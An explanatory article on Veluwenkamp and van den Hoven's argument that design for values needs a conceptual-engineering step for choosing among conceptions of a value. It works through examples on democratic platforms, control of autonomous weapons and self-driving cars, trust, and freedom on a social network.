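# Herman Veluwenkamp and Jeroen van den Hoven on design for values and conceptual engineering

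## What did Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven argue?

Design for Values, an approach in the ethics of technology, turns moral values into requirements for a technology while engineers are still designing it. In *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023) argue that somebody has to decide which version of a value the team is designing for, because people can spell out a value such as democracy in several ways, and each leads to different technical requirements. They want designers to make this choice openly, using a method from conceptual engineering, which is the practice of evaluating and designing concepts, including new ones, and putting them into use, instead of only describing the concepts people have.

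Their opening example is a social media platform whose makers want it to be democratic. On a deliberative view, democracy is mainly a matter of citizens reasoning together before they decide. On a direct view, citizens vote on the issues themselves, and on a "liquid" view they may also lend their vote to someone they trust. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven say that deliberative democracy needs completely different architectures and mechanisms from direct or liquid democracy. They also distinguish views that make voting central from views that make contestation central, meaning people's power to challenge decisions. Designers who hold the first view will work on secure and efficient voting technology, while those who hold the second will focus on how the platform supplies information and how users can protest. Both groups could sincerely say they are designing for democracy. Similarly, a designer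 who understands trust as confidence in someone's reliability has to give users different evidence from a designer who understands it in moral terms.

These examples are brief, and different requirements don't always conflict. A platform can have both ballots and a complaints channel. But money and developers' time are limited, and some versions of a value do exclude each other, as Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven argue two versions of control do for autonomous weapons. A team that never discusses which version to design for will probably still favor some, since whatever it builds will suit some versions better than others.

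### Where the argument came from

The publications that the University of Groningen lists for Veluwenkamp cover control over autonomous systems, "responsibility gaps" (harms for which nobody seems answerable) and the ethics of choosing concepts. Van den Hoven, of Delft University of Technology, has written on privacy and ethical design, and co-wrote the chapter *Value-sensitive Design* (2009) with Noemi Manders-Huits.

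Philosophers at Delft spent decades translating ethical values into design requirements. By their own account, they began to doubt the concepts they were translating at the end of 2020, when a group there started to argue that many debates in the philosophy of technology are really disputes about which concepts to use. Its first publication, under the name Digital Philosophy Group of TU Delft, was the popular article *Tech Philosophers Explain The Bigger Issues With Digital Platforms, And Some Ways Forward* (2021), which the website 3 Quarks Daily ran that February. The Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* prompted the article, which proposed Design for Values as one remedy.

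An academic paper followed. Veluwenkamp, Capasso and colleagues (2022), in *Technology as Driver for Morally Motivated Conceptual Engineering*, took up debates about control, critical thinking and freedom, and argued that the philosophers involved were already doing conceptual engineering without calling it that. (The colleagues were Jonne Maas and Lavinia Marin, and van den Hoven suggested many of the paper's introductory examples.)

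The example of critical thinking shows why a dispute about a concept might matter to an engineer. After the Second World War, educators came to treat critical thinking as a set of individual skills and virtues that would help citizens see through propaganda. Applied to social media, that conception implies that schools should remedy misinformation by training users, and that users who spread it are to blame for failing to think. Veluwenkamp and colleagues regard this as close to blaming the victim, because a personalized feed makes reflection so hard. They propose a conception that covers both the thinker and the environment. On this conception, designers should slow users down, show them a wider range of sources and personalize less.

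In their 2023 paper, Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven apply this idea to requirements engineering, the part of a project where a team writes down what the product must do.

### Design for Values and the value hierarchy

Design for Values is related to an older approach, Value Sensitive Design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed in the computer science field of human-computer interaction. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven date its start to the early 1990s, while Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, dates it to the 1980s. Value Sensitive Design emphasizes finding out what stakeholders value and involving them in the design process, including people who are affected by a system but never use it. Design for Values borrowed a great deal from this work but developed within the ethics of technology. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven describe its focus as pragmatic, since it is meant to make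 ethics work in engineering practice.

The boundary between design for values and Value Sensitive Design is loose, and Van de Poel, a Delft colleague, uses the first term to cover both. He also cautions that some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race or gender, but that this does not make discrimination morally valuable. Designers therefore cannot simply accept the values that stakeholders report, and have to consider which values there is reason to pursue. This matters for Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven's argument because a survey could settle what a value means if the value were just whatever people said it was.

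The main tool of Design for Values is the value hierarchy, a scheme with values at the top, norms for the context in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), a blog post on a lecture by Van de Poel, gives a worked example about housing for chickens:

- Value: animal welfare.
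- Norm: a hen should have enough living space.
- Requirements: at least 450 cm² of floor per hen, and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area.

A designer can work down the scheme, making the value more specific at each step until there is something an engineer can measure. Someone examining a finished design can work up the scheme, starting from the 450 cm² and asking what purpose that figure was meant to serve.

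The blogger also complained that Van de Poel's slide showed only three layers, although he had spent much of the lecture on rival ways of understanding a value. The blogger wanted a fourth layer for that step, but did not know whether another understanding of animal welfare would have led to other norms. It might have. Someone who takes welfare to be freedom from pain and disease will care a lot about hygiene and veterinary care, while someone who takes it to be a life of natural behavior will want the hen to have litter to scratch in, and may think that a few more square centimeters of bare floor hardly help.

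So people working on Design for Values already knew that the understanding of a value shapes the requirements. Van de Poel separates *conceptualizing* a value, which means clarifying what it is, from *specifying* it, which means translating it into norms and requirements for a particular context. His example is privacy in an e-health app:

| What privacy is | What the app needs |
|---|---|
| Secrecy | It collects as little personal data as possible, stores it anonymously if it can, and deletes it after some time |
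| Control over one's information | An interface where users decide who gets which data and can later change their minds, plus a database that keeps track of those decisions |
| Contextual integrity (data flows only where the norms of the setting allow, so to a doctor and not to an employer) | Designers establish the norms for sharing beforehand and build them into the app |

The computer ethicist Helen Nissenbaum had made much the same point in 2005 about hospital records. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven grant that the field already recognizes the need for a conceptual stage, and that they have contributed to it themselves, but they argue that two things are missing from it.

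Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven say that conceptual work in Design for Values mostly surveys existing conceptions of a value rather than making new ones. Van de Poel, for example, takes all three of his conceptions of privacy from the existing moral and legal literature. He does accept that the best understanding of a value can change. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in camera, struck people as intrusive even when the wearer wasn't recording, so designers had to consider privacy in physical space as well as privacy of information. But designers can recognize that an old conception is no longer adequate without knowing how to make a better one.

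Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven also argue that the field lacks a general method for choosing among conceptions of a value. Van de Poel's later overview largely supports this claim. He lists disagreement about the best conception of a value as one of four kinds of conflict between stakeholders, and suggests handling such conflicts by looking for a design that everyone can accept, negotiating, or deliberating. These approaches might produce agreement, but they give no criterion for judging which conception is better for the technology in question. Van de Poel also warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of the powerful. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven propose a three-phase method that starts from what a concept is for.

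### What counts as a version of the same value

Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven take their definition of conceptual engineering from David Chalmers's *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?* (2020). Chalmers starts from what engineers do in general, which is roughly to design, build and analyze things, and adjusts the verbs for concepts. He points out that engineers build new bridges as well as repair old ones, so it would be odd to reserve the word "engineering" for repairs. The effort to make "marriage" cover same-sex couples revises an existing concept, while Miranda Fricker's concept of epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a knower, is closer to a new one. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven adopt this broad definition, which supports their complaint that Design for Values neglects new conceptions.

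If designers may revise concepts, they could abuse that freedom. A team that decides for itself what "justice" means could presumably choose a definition that is easy to satisfy. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven therefore need to say when a team has settled on a version of a value and when it has started talking about something else, and they set out a short account of meaning to do this.

Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven begin by observing that the content of ordinary words is partly indeterminate. Everyday use of "justice" does not settle every case, so there are several ways to make the word precise. John Rawls, for example, proposed that something is just if and only if it satisfies his two principles, which (roughly) guarantee everyone equal basic liberties and allow social and economic inequalities only under fair equality of opportunity and to the benefit of the worst off. Veluwenkamp and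 van den Hoven call any complete way of making an expression precise, without changing the topic, a *conception* of that topic. Rawls's proposal is a conception of justice, and a critic with different principles may have another. The proposal that a thing is just if and only if it is hot is at least as precise as Rawls's, but it changes the topic, so it is not a conception of justice.

Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven assume that two precise contents are conceptions of the same topic if they fulfill the same *function*, which is roughly what having the concept allows people to do. Rawls wanted a conception of justice that would supply "principles for assigning rights and duties". A utilitarian's principles could do that too, so Rawls and the utilitarian really disagree. Temperature can't, so a proposal that defines justice in terms of temperature changes the topic. Veluwenkamp and colleagues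 had drawn on the same passage of Rawls in 2022, with a blue sky as the example instead of heat, but they left open whether a shared role is always what makes two conceptions about the same topic. In the 2023 paper, he and van den Hoven commit to the view that a shared function does this.

Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven say that functions differ between contexts, so what counts as a change of topic differs too. They say less about how finely to describe a function within one context, though that description partly determines what designers can choose. On the democratic platform, if the function of "democracy" is to let people govern themselves, then voting and contestation are both candidates and the designers have a real choice. If the function is to add up individual preferences into a decision, contestation starts to look like a change of topic.

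Finally, Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven argue that expressions get their content from patterns in how people use them. They describe these patterns as *inferential roles*, meaning what a speaker is committed to accept by using an expression. Someone who calls a platform democratic in the voting sense has to accept that its users can vote on decisions, while someone who uses the contestation sense has to accept that users can challenge them. Engineering a concept then means working out which of these commitments ought to go with the word. The idea suits designers well because such a commitment already resembles a norm in a value hierarchy, and an engineer can then ask what the software must do to make it true.

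Jorem and Löhr (2022), in *Inferentialist conceptual engineering*, give an independent reason to focus on inferences. They point out that a set of things is not better or worse just as a set. The set of all married couples is not an improvement on the set of married couples made up of one man and one woman. People cared about who counts as married because rights and duties follow from being married. If nothing had followed from it, people would have had little to fight over, and a conceptual engineer would have nothing to improve.

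Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven assume all this without defending it. They call their assumptions independently plausible and say that most of their argument would also hold on the alternatives. They also try to assume little, since a philosopher who thinks that meaning rests on what words refer to can still agree that words have inferential roles.

Herman Cappelen, whose book *Fixing Language* (2018) shaped much of the recent debate, describes conceptual engineering without appealing to concepts or inferences. As Koch, Löhr and Pinder (2023) explain in *Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering*, he thinks conceptual engineers are trying to change the *intensions* of words, the rules that fix what a word applies to in each possible situation. Cappelen agrees that a word's intension can change while the topic stays the same, though he has no account of what a topic is, and he doubts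 that anyone has much control over such changes. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven's central observation is compatible with his view, since a team that applies "democratic" by one rule will still write different requirements from a team that applies it by another. Their standard for ranking conceptions is harder to reconcile with it. They rank one conception above another if it serves the concept's function better, and a rule for applying a word doesn't specify a function.

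Chalmers is closer to them. He takes concepts themselves to be what people engineer, and he judges a concept by the roles it can play, which is not far from judging it by its function. He differs from them on how much it matters to keep the same topic. He thinks most philosophical words have many concepts around them, suited to different roles, and that people can often keep several of these. When a critic objects that a new concept under a new word changes the subject, Chalmers is often happy to agree and add that the new subject is interesting. That reply works better for a philosopher than for a design team, because a client who asked for a democratic platform and got something else under a better name would have grounds to complain.

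## How does the choice of a concept of control change what gets built?

Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven's main example is the autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a human approving each attack. Critics object that nobody seems to be responsible when such a weapon kills the wrong people. The meaning of "control" partly determines whether the critics are right and what engineers would have to build to answer them.

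### Sparrow's argument

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft makes no mistake about the facts and bombs them for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would burden its own side too much. A prosecutor would charge a human pilot who did this with a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom the prosecutor should charge when there is no human pilot.

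Sparrow rules out the programmers, because they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and because a machine that learns from experience will make choices they did not foresee. He compares them to parents whose children have left home. He rules out the machine as well, because he thinks we can only hold something responsible if we can punish it, and we can't punish something that doesn't suffer. That leaves the officer who sent it. Armies hold an officer responsible when an artillery shell lands off target, since he accepted that risk when he gave the order to fire. But a shell doesn't choose its target, and if the weapon really does, blaming the officer means blaming him for decisions he did not control. Sparrow also holds that nobody can fight a just war unless someone can answer for the people killed in it, so he concludes that it would be unethical to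 use these weapons.

Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven reduce this to two inferences, which together make up the conception they call operational control:

- A is responsible for outcome O → A is in control of O.
- A is in control of O → A can, or at some point could, causally influence O.

The arrow marks what a speaker ought to accept. Someone who says that Yantha is responsible for a drone's bombing of innocent people ought to accept that she was in control of the bombing, and therefore that she could causally influence it. Someone who denies that she could influence it can't consistently call her responsible for it. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven add that a weapon's autonomy rules out direct causal interaction by a human. It follows that nobody is responsible for what the weapon does, and that a team designing for responsibility can't build it.

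Sparrow's argument depends on the word "direct". An officer who launches a drone has, in the ordinary sense, causally influenced whatever it bombs, and Sparrow says that orders influence the machine's actions without determining them. If any influence counted, the officer would have operational control and the conclusion would not follow. The argument needs something like the narrower definition that Veluwenkamp and colleagues gave in 2022, on which a person has operational control as long as she is physically capable of intervening in the system's operation.

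The narrower definition also makes the engineers' task clearer. They would have to keep a person able to stop or redirect the weapon, which probably means a communications link that survives jamming and a pause before each attack long enough for a person to think. Sparrow grants that human approval of each attack would avoid his problem for a while. He doubts that armies would keep it, because enemies will attack the link and because there may soon be too little time for a person to decide, especially in air combat.

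### Robust tracking control

Johannes Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, replies with a different conception, robust tracking control. An agent controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order the agent can give such that:

1. if the agent gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
2. if the agent did not give the order, the outcome would not occur in any relevantly similar situation.

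Both conditions are counterfactual, meaning they concern what would happen as well as what did. An officer who orders the sun to rise meets condition 1 but not condition 2.

Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven keep the inference from responsibility to control but change what control implies. Whoever says that A is in control of O now has to accept that O tracks A's decisions, but not that A could intervene. The requirement at the bottom of the value hierarchy therefore becomes that the weapon's effects reliably follow the commander's orders, and engineers can try to meet it even for a weapon that flies alone. The machine that Sparrow's conception prohibited may now be acceptable as far as control goes.

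Suppose an officer orders a drone to destroy an empty ammunition depot at four in the morning. The drone flies for three hours in radio silence, so nobody can recall it, and then destroys the depot. If control means being able to intervene, the officer lost control at takeoff, and a team that wanted to preserve it would give up radio silence and install a radio link and an abort command. If control means robust tracking, the team can leave the radio off and work on reliability. It might simulate a thousand missions with the order, varying the wind, light and enemy jamming, to check that the drone always destroys the depot, and a thousand without the order to check that it never attacks by itself.

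Suppose the drone misses in three of the first thousand situations. The definition covers all relevantly similar situations, so the officer's control is in doubt unless the team can argue that those three were not relevantly similar. Himmelreich sets aside the question of how to define relevant similarity, so an engineer who wants a pass mark has to find one elsewhere.

A team could build a reliable drone that also has an abort command. The incompatibility Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven have in mind concerns weapons that no human can interrupt, which operational control excludes but robust tracking control does not. But the requirements can also conflict with each other. If a second person holds the abort command, the depot may survive even though the officer ordered its destruction, so the outcome no longer tracks the officer's order. Himmelreich avoids such cases by assuming that no two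 people in the military hierarchy control the same thing.

In a variant of this case, the officer tells the drone to patrol a valley and destroy any depot it finds, and it destroys a grain store. It would have flown past in slightly different light. This bombing does not track the order, and Himmelreich accepts that in such cases the commander does not control the particular bombing. The commander does control the broader outcome that the drone goes out and bombs either some target or none, since that would not happen without the order. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome and concludes that the commander has to answer for taking the risk. He compares this to the case of a mountain rescue commander who orders a dangerous rescue in which the climber and a ranger die. She may have done nothing blameworthy, but people can still ask her to justify her decision.

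So Sparrow and Himmelreich agree on more than the 2023 version suggests, since neither thinks that the commander controls the particular bombing. Himmelreich describes his argument as half a definition of control and half a set of distinctions among the things a commander controls. The distinctions may matter more, because a commander can causally influence whether the drone goes out at all, and someone who kept the operational conception could also say that he controls that risk. Himmelreich mentions other replies to Sparrow, including theories on which people are sometimes responsible for things they don't control. The weapons example therefore shows that changing the conception of control can change the requirements, but not that Sparrow's opponents have to change it.

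Control is necessary for responsibility, and tracking is necessary for control, but neither is sufficient. If the drone passes every test, the team has removed one objection to holding the officer responsible, but it hasn't proved that he is. For example, the manufacturer may have misled him about what the drone could do. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven therefore claim only that a weapon that meets the requirement is compatible with justifiably holding people responsible.

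Himmelreich offers his two conditions as *sufficient* for control, although he also seems to treat them as necessary when he denies that the commander controls a particular bombing. He says that control is at most part of what makes someone responsible. The person must also have been able to foresee the harm, and he thinks commanders usually can, because anyone can foresee that mistakes happen in war.

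Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven do not say which conception of control is better. They call the example simplified and use it to show that somebody has to choose a conception.

### Self-driving cars

Veluwenkamp does choose between concepts of control for cars. In *Impactful Conceptual Engineering* (2025), he assigns control two functions on the road: to reduce the risk we expose others to, and to allow people to attribute responsibility appropriately. He writes that operational control is the dominant conception for self-driving cars but does not serve these functions well. In *The distinction between generic and specific concepts and why it matters* (2025), Van de Poel quotes these steps as a model of how conceptual engineering proceeds, though he doubts that anyone could redesign the concept of control for every context at once.

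Veluwenkamp and colleagues had argued that understanding control as operational control leads to conclusions that conflict with our moral judgments. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, has operational control as long as she can physically intervene. She is therefore a candidate for blame whenever something goes wrong, even if she didn't know enough to intervene properly. In a fully autonomous car nobody can intervene, so nobody has control, which implies that governments should forbid such cars. The conclusion about the driver is hard to defend. But some people would be happy to forbid a car that nobody can stop, so the conclusion about autonomous cars is a weaker reason to give up this conception of control.

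The replacement is meaningful human control. In the definition van de Poel quotes, agent A has meaningful human control over a system if and only if the system tracks A's reasons and its design ensures that a "tracing condition" applies to A. Both conditions come from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Campaigners and diplomats were already using the phrase in debates about weapons, but policymakers and designers had no detailed theory of what it meant. It had to mean more than having a human "in the loop", who might only push a button by reflex whenever a light goes on.

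The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, like Himmelreich, took the word "tracking" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, but they want the system's behavior to follow reasons, whereas Himmelreich wants the outcome to follow an order. A car that always obeys the command to drive to the station, and drives through a crowd to get there, does well by Himmelreich's definition but badly by theirs.

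A system can also give the right answers without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. An engineer who wants a car to track pedestrians therefore has to vary the background deliberately, since a high score on ordinary footage could come from a similar coincidence.

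The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately blame them, or react in some other moral way, for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each group meets only one of the two requirements, so nobody satisfies the condition.

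A team designing a car for operational control has to provide a brake pedal, a steering wheel and some way for the driver to take over. Designing for meaningful human control requires more. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think the car should obey all the traffic rules and some of the unwritten conventions, but perhaps not an individual driver's interpretation of them. If it can't deal safely with cyclists, the authorities could give it a separate lane. Someone has to find out whether drivers are in practice able and motivated to take over when they should, and the driving test may have to change. A manufacturer could not do all this alone, since some of it concerns roads and institutions.

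The longer list is also less definite. An engineer can test whether a brake works, but before she can test whether a car responds to the relevant moral reasons, she needs to know which reasons are relevant and whose they are. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people who accept the tracking condition may still disagree about whether a given system meets it. Choosing a conception of control therefore answers some of the engineer's questions but also raises new moral ones.

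The two published versions of meaningful human control differ on whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) let a system track the reasons of designers or lawmakers instead of the driver's, and they present tracking and tracing only as necessary conditions. Veluwenkamp's (2025) "if and only if" makes the conditions jointly sufficient and ties both to a single agent. If a car tracks the lawmakers' reasons but only an engineer at the manufacturer meets the tracing condition, the car might be under meaningful human control in the 2018 sense without any one person having that control in the 2025 sense. This difference matters if one purpose of the concept is to help us decide whom to hold responsible.

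### Responsibility gaps and contestable systems

Philosophers can treat responsibility in the same way. Himmelreich found no exact definition of a "responsibility gap" in the literature, so he supplied one. By his definition, a gap arises when something that can act but isn't a moral agent does something nobody is responsible for, though a human who did the same thing would be responsible. He noticed that this definition is too broad because it also applies to animals.

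Veluwenkamp's *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) revises the concept of a responsibility gap by dividing it into epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. The names suggest that the first are problems of knowledge and the second are problems about who has control, in which case they would presumably need different remedies. Better records might help investigators find out who was responsible for a crash, but they would do little for a driver who never had the control that others expected her to have. The division also fits with the call by Veluwenkamp and colleagues in 2022 for a more acceptable distribution of control and responsibility among companies, developers and regulators.

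Himmelreich took a similar approach in *Responsible AI through Conceptual Engineering* (2022), written with Sebastian Köhler, which van de Poel counts among the case studies of conceptual engineering in technology. Himmelreich's earlier article on weapons had offered robust tracking control as a plausible sense of "control" as people already use the word. Conceptual engineers also ask whether people should use the word in that sense.

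The University of Groningen also lists an article by Veluwenkamp and Stefan Buijsman whose title links control to design advice, *Design for operator contestability: control over autonomous systems by introducing defeaters*. In epistemology, a defeater is something that undermines a person's justification for a belief, as when someone who sees a wall that looks red learns that a red lamp is shining on it. The corresponding advice to a designer is to give the operator access to reasons for doubting the system's output.

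Aircraft collision avoidance systems show why the choice of concept might matter. These systems, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, steer a plane away from another that is dangerously close. Pilots defer to the system by default but may override it, for example when the other pilot is obviously overriding his own. An override switch is enough for operational control. But a pilot who can't tell that the other pilot is overriding his system has no reason to use the switch, so the designers also have to think about what the first pilot can see. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers are obliged not to make it unduly difficult for users to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do.

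### Trust

Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven claim in one sentence that the two conceptions of trust call for different evidence, but they don't say what that evidence would be. Suppose an app manages an elderly person's savings. If trust is confidence in reliability, the app should show its error rate and a record of the payments it has made. If trust is moral, the user will also want to know things that even a perfect payment record would not show, such as whether the company earns a commission on the funds it recommends and what it does when its interests conflict with the user's.

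In a harder case, Veluwenkamp and colleagues ask whether blockchains and quantum encryption, which can guarantee mathematically that people will keep to a contract, establish trust between the parties. They seem to on the reliability conception, since each party can be confident of what the other will do. On a moral conception, the guarantee may undermine trust, because someone who cannot break a promise has no chance to show that he would keep it voluntarily.

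## How should designers choose between rival versions of a value?

A team designing for trust still has to choose whether to design for reliability or for something moral. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven propose that the team decide what function the concept ought to have in its context, and then design for the conception that fulfills this function best. They take this approach from the philosopher Amie Thomasson's *A Pragmatic Method for Conceptual Ethics*.

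Thomasson calls her approach pragmatic and contrasts it with a "metaphysical" one, on which the best concepts match the deep structure of reality. She thinks nobody can explain how we would come to know that structure. Without that standard, though, the choice of concepts may look arbitrary. She answers this worry with the example of her child's nut allergy. A concept that covered whatever people call a nut would include coconuts and doughnuts but leave out cashews and almonds. "Tree nut" is a better concept for a parent who needs to predict an allergic reaction, and ordinary evidence shows why. So once people agree on a purpose, they can use the facts to work out which concept serves it. Two concepts may still serve it equally well, as two designs for a bridge can.

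Veluwenkamp and colleagues described both approaches in 2022 without endorsing either. They also distinguished "relativists", who think that no conception of a concept is better than another, from "imperialists", who think that the best conception in one context is the best in all of them. The 2023 standard is hard to reconcile with either view, because it allows one conception to be better than another, but only for a particular function in a particular context. The best conception of freedom for a social network may therefore be a poor one for a prison.

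### Discovering what a concept does now

The method has three phases. In the discovery phase, the team finds out what function the concept currently has. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven compare this to reverse engineering, in which an engineer works out what an object is for by taking it apart and watching how it behaves. Thomasson uses the example of malware. An analyst can study what a malicious program does even if she doesn't know who wrote it or why. Similarly, a philosopher can ask what people do with a concept that they couldn't do as well, or at all, without it.

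Miranda Fricker did this for blame by starting from a paradigm case, in which a wronged person tells the wrongdoer, with some feeling, that he is at fault. She concluded that the point of blame is to make the wrongdoer see things partly from the other person's point of view, and so to change his reasons. She then showed that other kinds of blame, such as blaming oneself, can be derived from this one, as they must be if she had the right paradigm.

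The alternative is genealogy, which explains a concept through its history, some of which may be fictional. In *When Genealogy Is Called For*, Matthieu Queloz describes an approach that starts with simpler forms of a practice and works from their purpose toward the complicated practice people have now.

Fricker's approach is easier, and Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven think it suits concepts that have a clear central case and answer a need people still have. Genealogy suits practices that are too varied to have a central case, and concepts that answered a need people had in the past. The moral "ought", as Elizabeth Anscombe described it, seems to be one of these older concepts. She argued that the word originally tracked divine law and that people kept using it after they dropped the theology. Someone who studied only how people use "ought" today could easily miss this. Nietzsche went further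 and used the disreputable origins of morality as an argument against it. Critics suspect this argument confuses where a belief came from with whether it is justified. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven avoid the problem by using history only to describe a concept's function and leaving the evaluation for later.

### Deciding what it should do

A concept can have a function and still be harmful. Thomasson points out that some concepts, like some weapons and fences, serve only those with the power to keep them in use. In the justification phase, the team therefore asks whether the function is worth having.

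The main example is Sally Haslanger's work on race and gender. She argued that our current concepts help to carry out and legitimize discrimination, so we have moral reasons to give them a different function, as "effective tools in the fight against injustice". She did not want to abolish them. As Thomasson explains, without a concept of race it is hard even to ask how being African American affects someone's job prospects or treatment by the police. In other cases it is right to drop the concept. Anscombe wanted to get rid of the moral "ought" if people could manage without it, and astronomers gave up "Vulcan", their name for a planet that was supposed to explain Mercury's orbit, because there was no such planet.

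A design team also has to check the concept's place in the value hierarchy. If the concept belongs to a norm in the middle layer, the team asks whether it is a proper translation of the value above it. For example, if control matters because responsibility does, then anyone who has control should be a suitable candidate for being held responsible. If the concept is the value at the top, the team asks whether it wants to design for that concept's function. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven say reasons for preferring one function to another may be moral, epistemic or prudential, but they give no rule for weighing these reasons, so two teams could follow the method faithfully and still disagree about which function to choose.

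### Keeping, making or converting a conception

In the construction phase, the team can keep a current conception, create a new one, or convert one from another context. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven recommend starting with the dominant conceptions, listing what each commits a speaker to, and checking whether these commitments serve the function.

Designers can keep a conception in one place and replace it elsewhere. Kevin Scharp, for example, thinks that our concept of truth is inconsistent because it leads to paradoxes, such as the one produced by the sentence "This sentence is false." He proposes replacements for certain theoretical work but would keep the old concept for everyday conversation, where the inconsistency does no harm.

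Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven offer only rules of thumb for creating a conception. One is to look at failures, since the ways people lack control over an autonomous system suggest what control involves. Another is to add commitments to an existing conception or remove them from it.

They also warn about compounds such as "digital trust", "e-health" and "cyber community". Because each word is familiar, a team may think it is converting an old conception when it is creating a new one, and may never define it. Suppose a bank asks for an app that supports digital trust. The customer might be trusting the bank, the software, or a stranger who wants to send her money, and the ordinary meaning of "trust" doesn't settle which of these the bank means. If the stranger cheats her, she can resent him, but it is less clear what she can resent if the software fails.

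Thomasson (2021), in *Conceptual engineering*, lists four situations that call for work on a concept, each with its own test of success. A concept may produce paradoxes, as truth does, and the new version should resolve them. It may fail at its function, or serve a function it shouldn't have, as racial slurs do. Or people may need a concept for something new, as the bank does with its app.

The concept of death has begun to fail at its function because ventilators made doctors' old test, breathing and circulation, unreliable, while organ transplants made the exact time of death important. Some doctors wanted to redefine death so that they could take organs sooner. As Thomasson reports, Bernard Gert, Charles Culver and K. Danner Clouser objected that these doctors had considered only how the concept is used in medicine. People also use it to decide when a funeral can go ahead and when survivors'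 benefits begin. A platform team that redefined "friend" to suit its recommendation algorithm could make the same mistake.

### A worked case: freedom on a social network

Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven take one value through the whole method. A nonprofit is developing an alternative to Facebook or Twitter, and its stakeholders say that the network should not limit users' freedom. The team puts freedom at the top of its value hierarchy and finds two dominant conceptions:

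- Negative freedom: A is free → there are no external obstacles for A.
- Positive freedom: A is free → A is able to control their own destiny in their own interest.

A team designing for negative freedom would interfere with users as little as possible, while a team designing for positive freedom would help them achieve goals that matter to them. If a user wants to spend less time online, the first team would leave her alone and the second might let her set a daily limit.

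In the discovery phase, Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven assume that the function of calling someone free is to indicate that the person stands in a desirable relation to the powerful. They call this function plausible but simplistic, and say that deriving it is beyond their paper's scope. In the justification phase, they suggest that this is what the stakeholders meant.

In the construction phase, Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven argue that both dominant conceptions of freedom fail. Social media companies could interfere massively in people's lives but arguably hold back, so a network could satisfy either conception without changing the imbalance of power. They therefore adapt a conception from political philosophy, freedom as non-domination, which Jonne Maas had already recommended for thinking about large technology companies. On this conception, a slave whose kind master never interferes is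 still unfree, because the master could take away the slave's privileges at will. They tentatively conclude that this conception serves the function better. The resulting norm is that the network should be decentralized, and the requirement is to use a blockchain (a record that many computers keep jointly) or another decentralization technique.

The conversion fits Hopster and Löhr's more general claim, in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, that people often engineer concepts to adapt them to new circumstances rather than to fix deficiencies. Negative freedom may be a perfectly good concept in other contexts.

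The choice of conception depends heavily on what function the team assumes the concept has. Non-domination is entirely about the powerful, whom neither dominant conception mentions. If the team had assumed that people call someone free to indicate which options are open to her, it might well have chosen negative freedom. The function would also have been hard to discover by Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven's own criteria. People speak of free prisoners, free markets and free afternoons, so there may be no central case to start from.

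The function doesn't settle the matter by itself, though. A defender of negative freedom could accept it and say that the desirable relation to the powerful is one in which they leave you alone. To answer her, Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven also need the premise that power can make a relation undesirable even when nobody uses it. She will probably reject that premise, since it is the central claim of people who favor non-domination. The example of the kind master gives the premise some independent support, since most people agree that his slave is unfree. But it isn't obvious that a user who can close her account is in a similar position.

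The function is also very broad, since being treated fairly is a desirable relation to the powerful too. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven test whether two conceptions share a topic by whether they share a function, so they may have to count fair treatment as a conception of freedom, though most people would call it justice.

The usual example of same-sex marriage has a similar weakness. Thomasson supposes that one function of marriage is to protect close relationships by giving them a special legal status, so it seems clear that marriage should include same-sex couples. An opponent would describe the function differently, perhaps as regulating who has children with whom, and the two sides would have to argue about this in the justification phase. In the social network example, Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven only guess at what the stakeholders meant. The stakeholders' wish that the network not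 limit freedom sounds at least as much like a request for non-interference. The team could ask them, but van de Poel's caution would still apply, since what stakeholders want isn't always what there is reason to pursue.

The claim that companies mostly hold back is also open to doubt. In 2022 Veluwenkamp and colleagues argued that personalized feeds make it very hard for users to reflect. If they are right, the feeds may already reduce positive freedom, and a team designing for positive freedom would have to change a lot.

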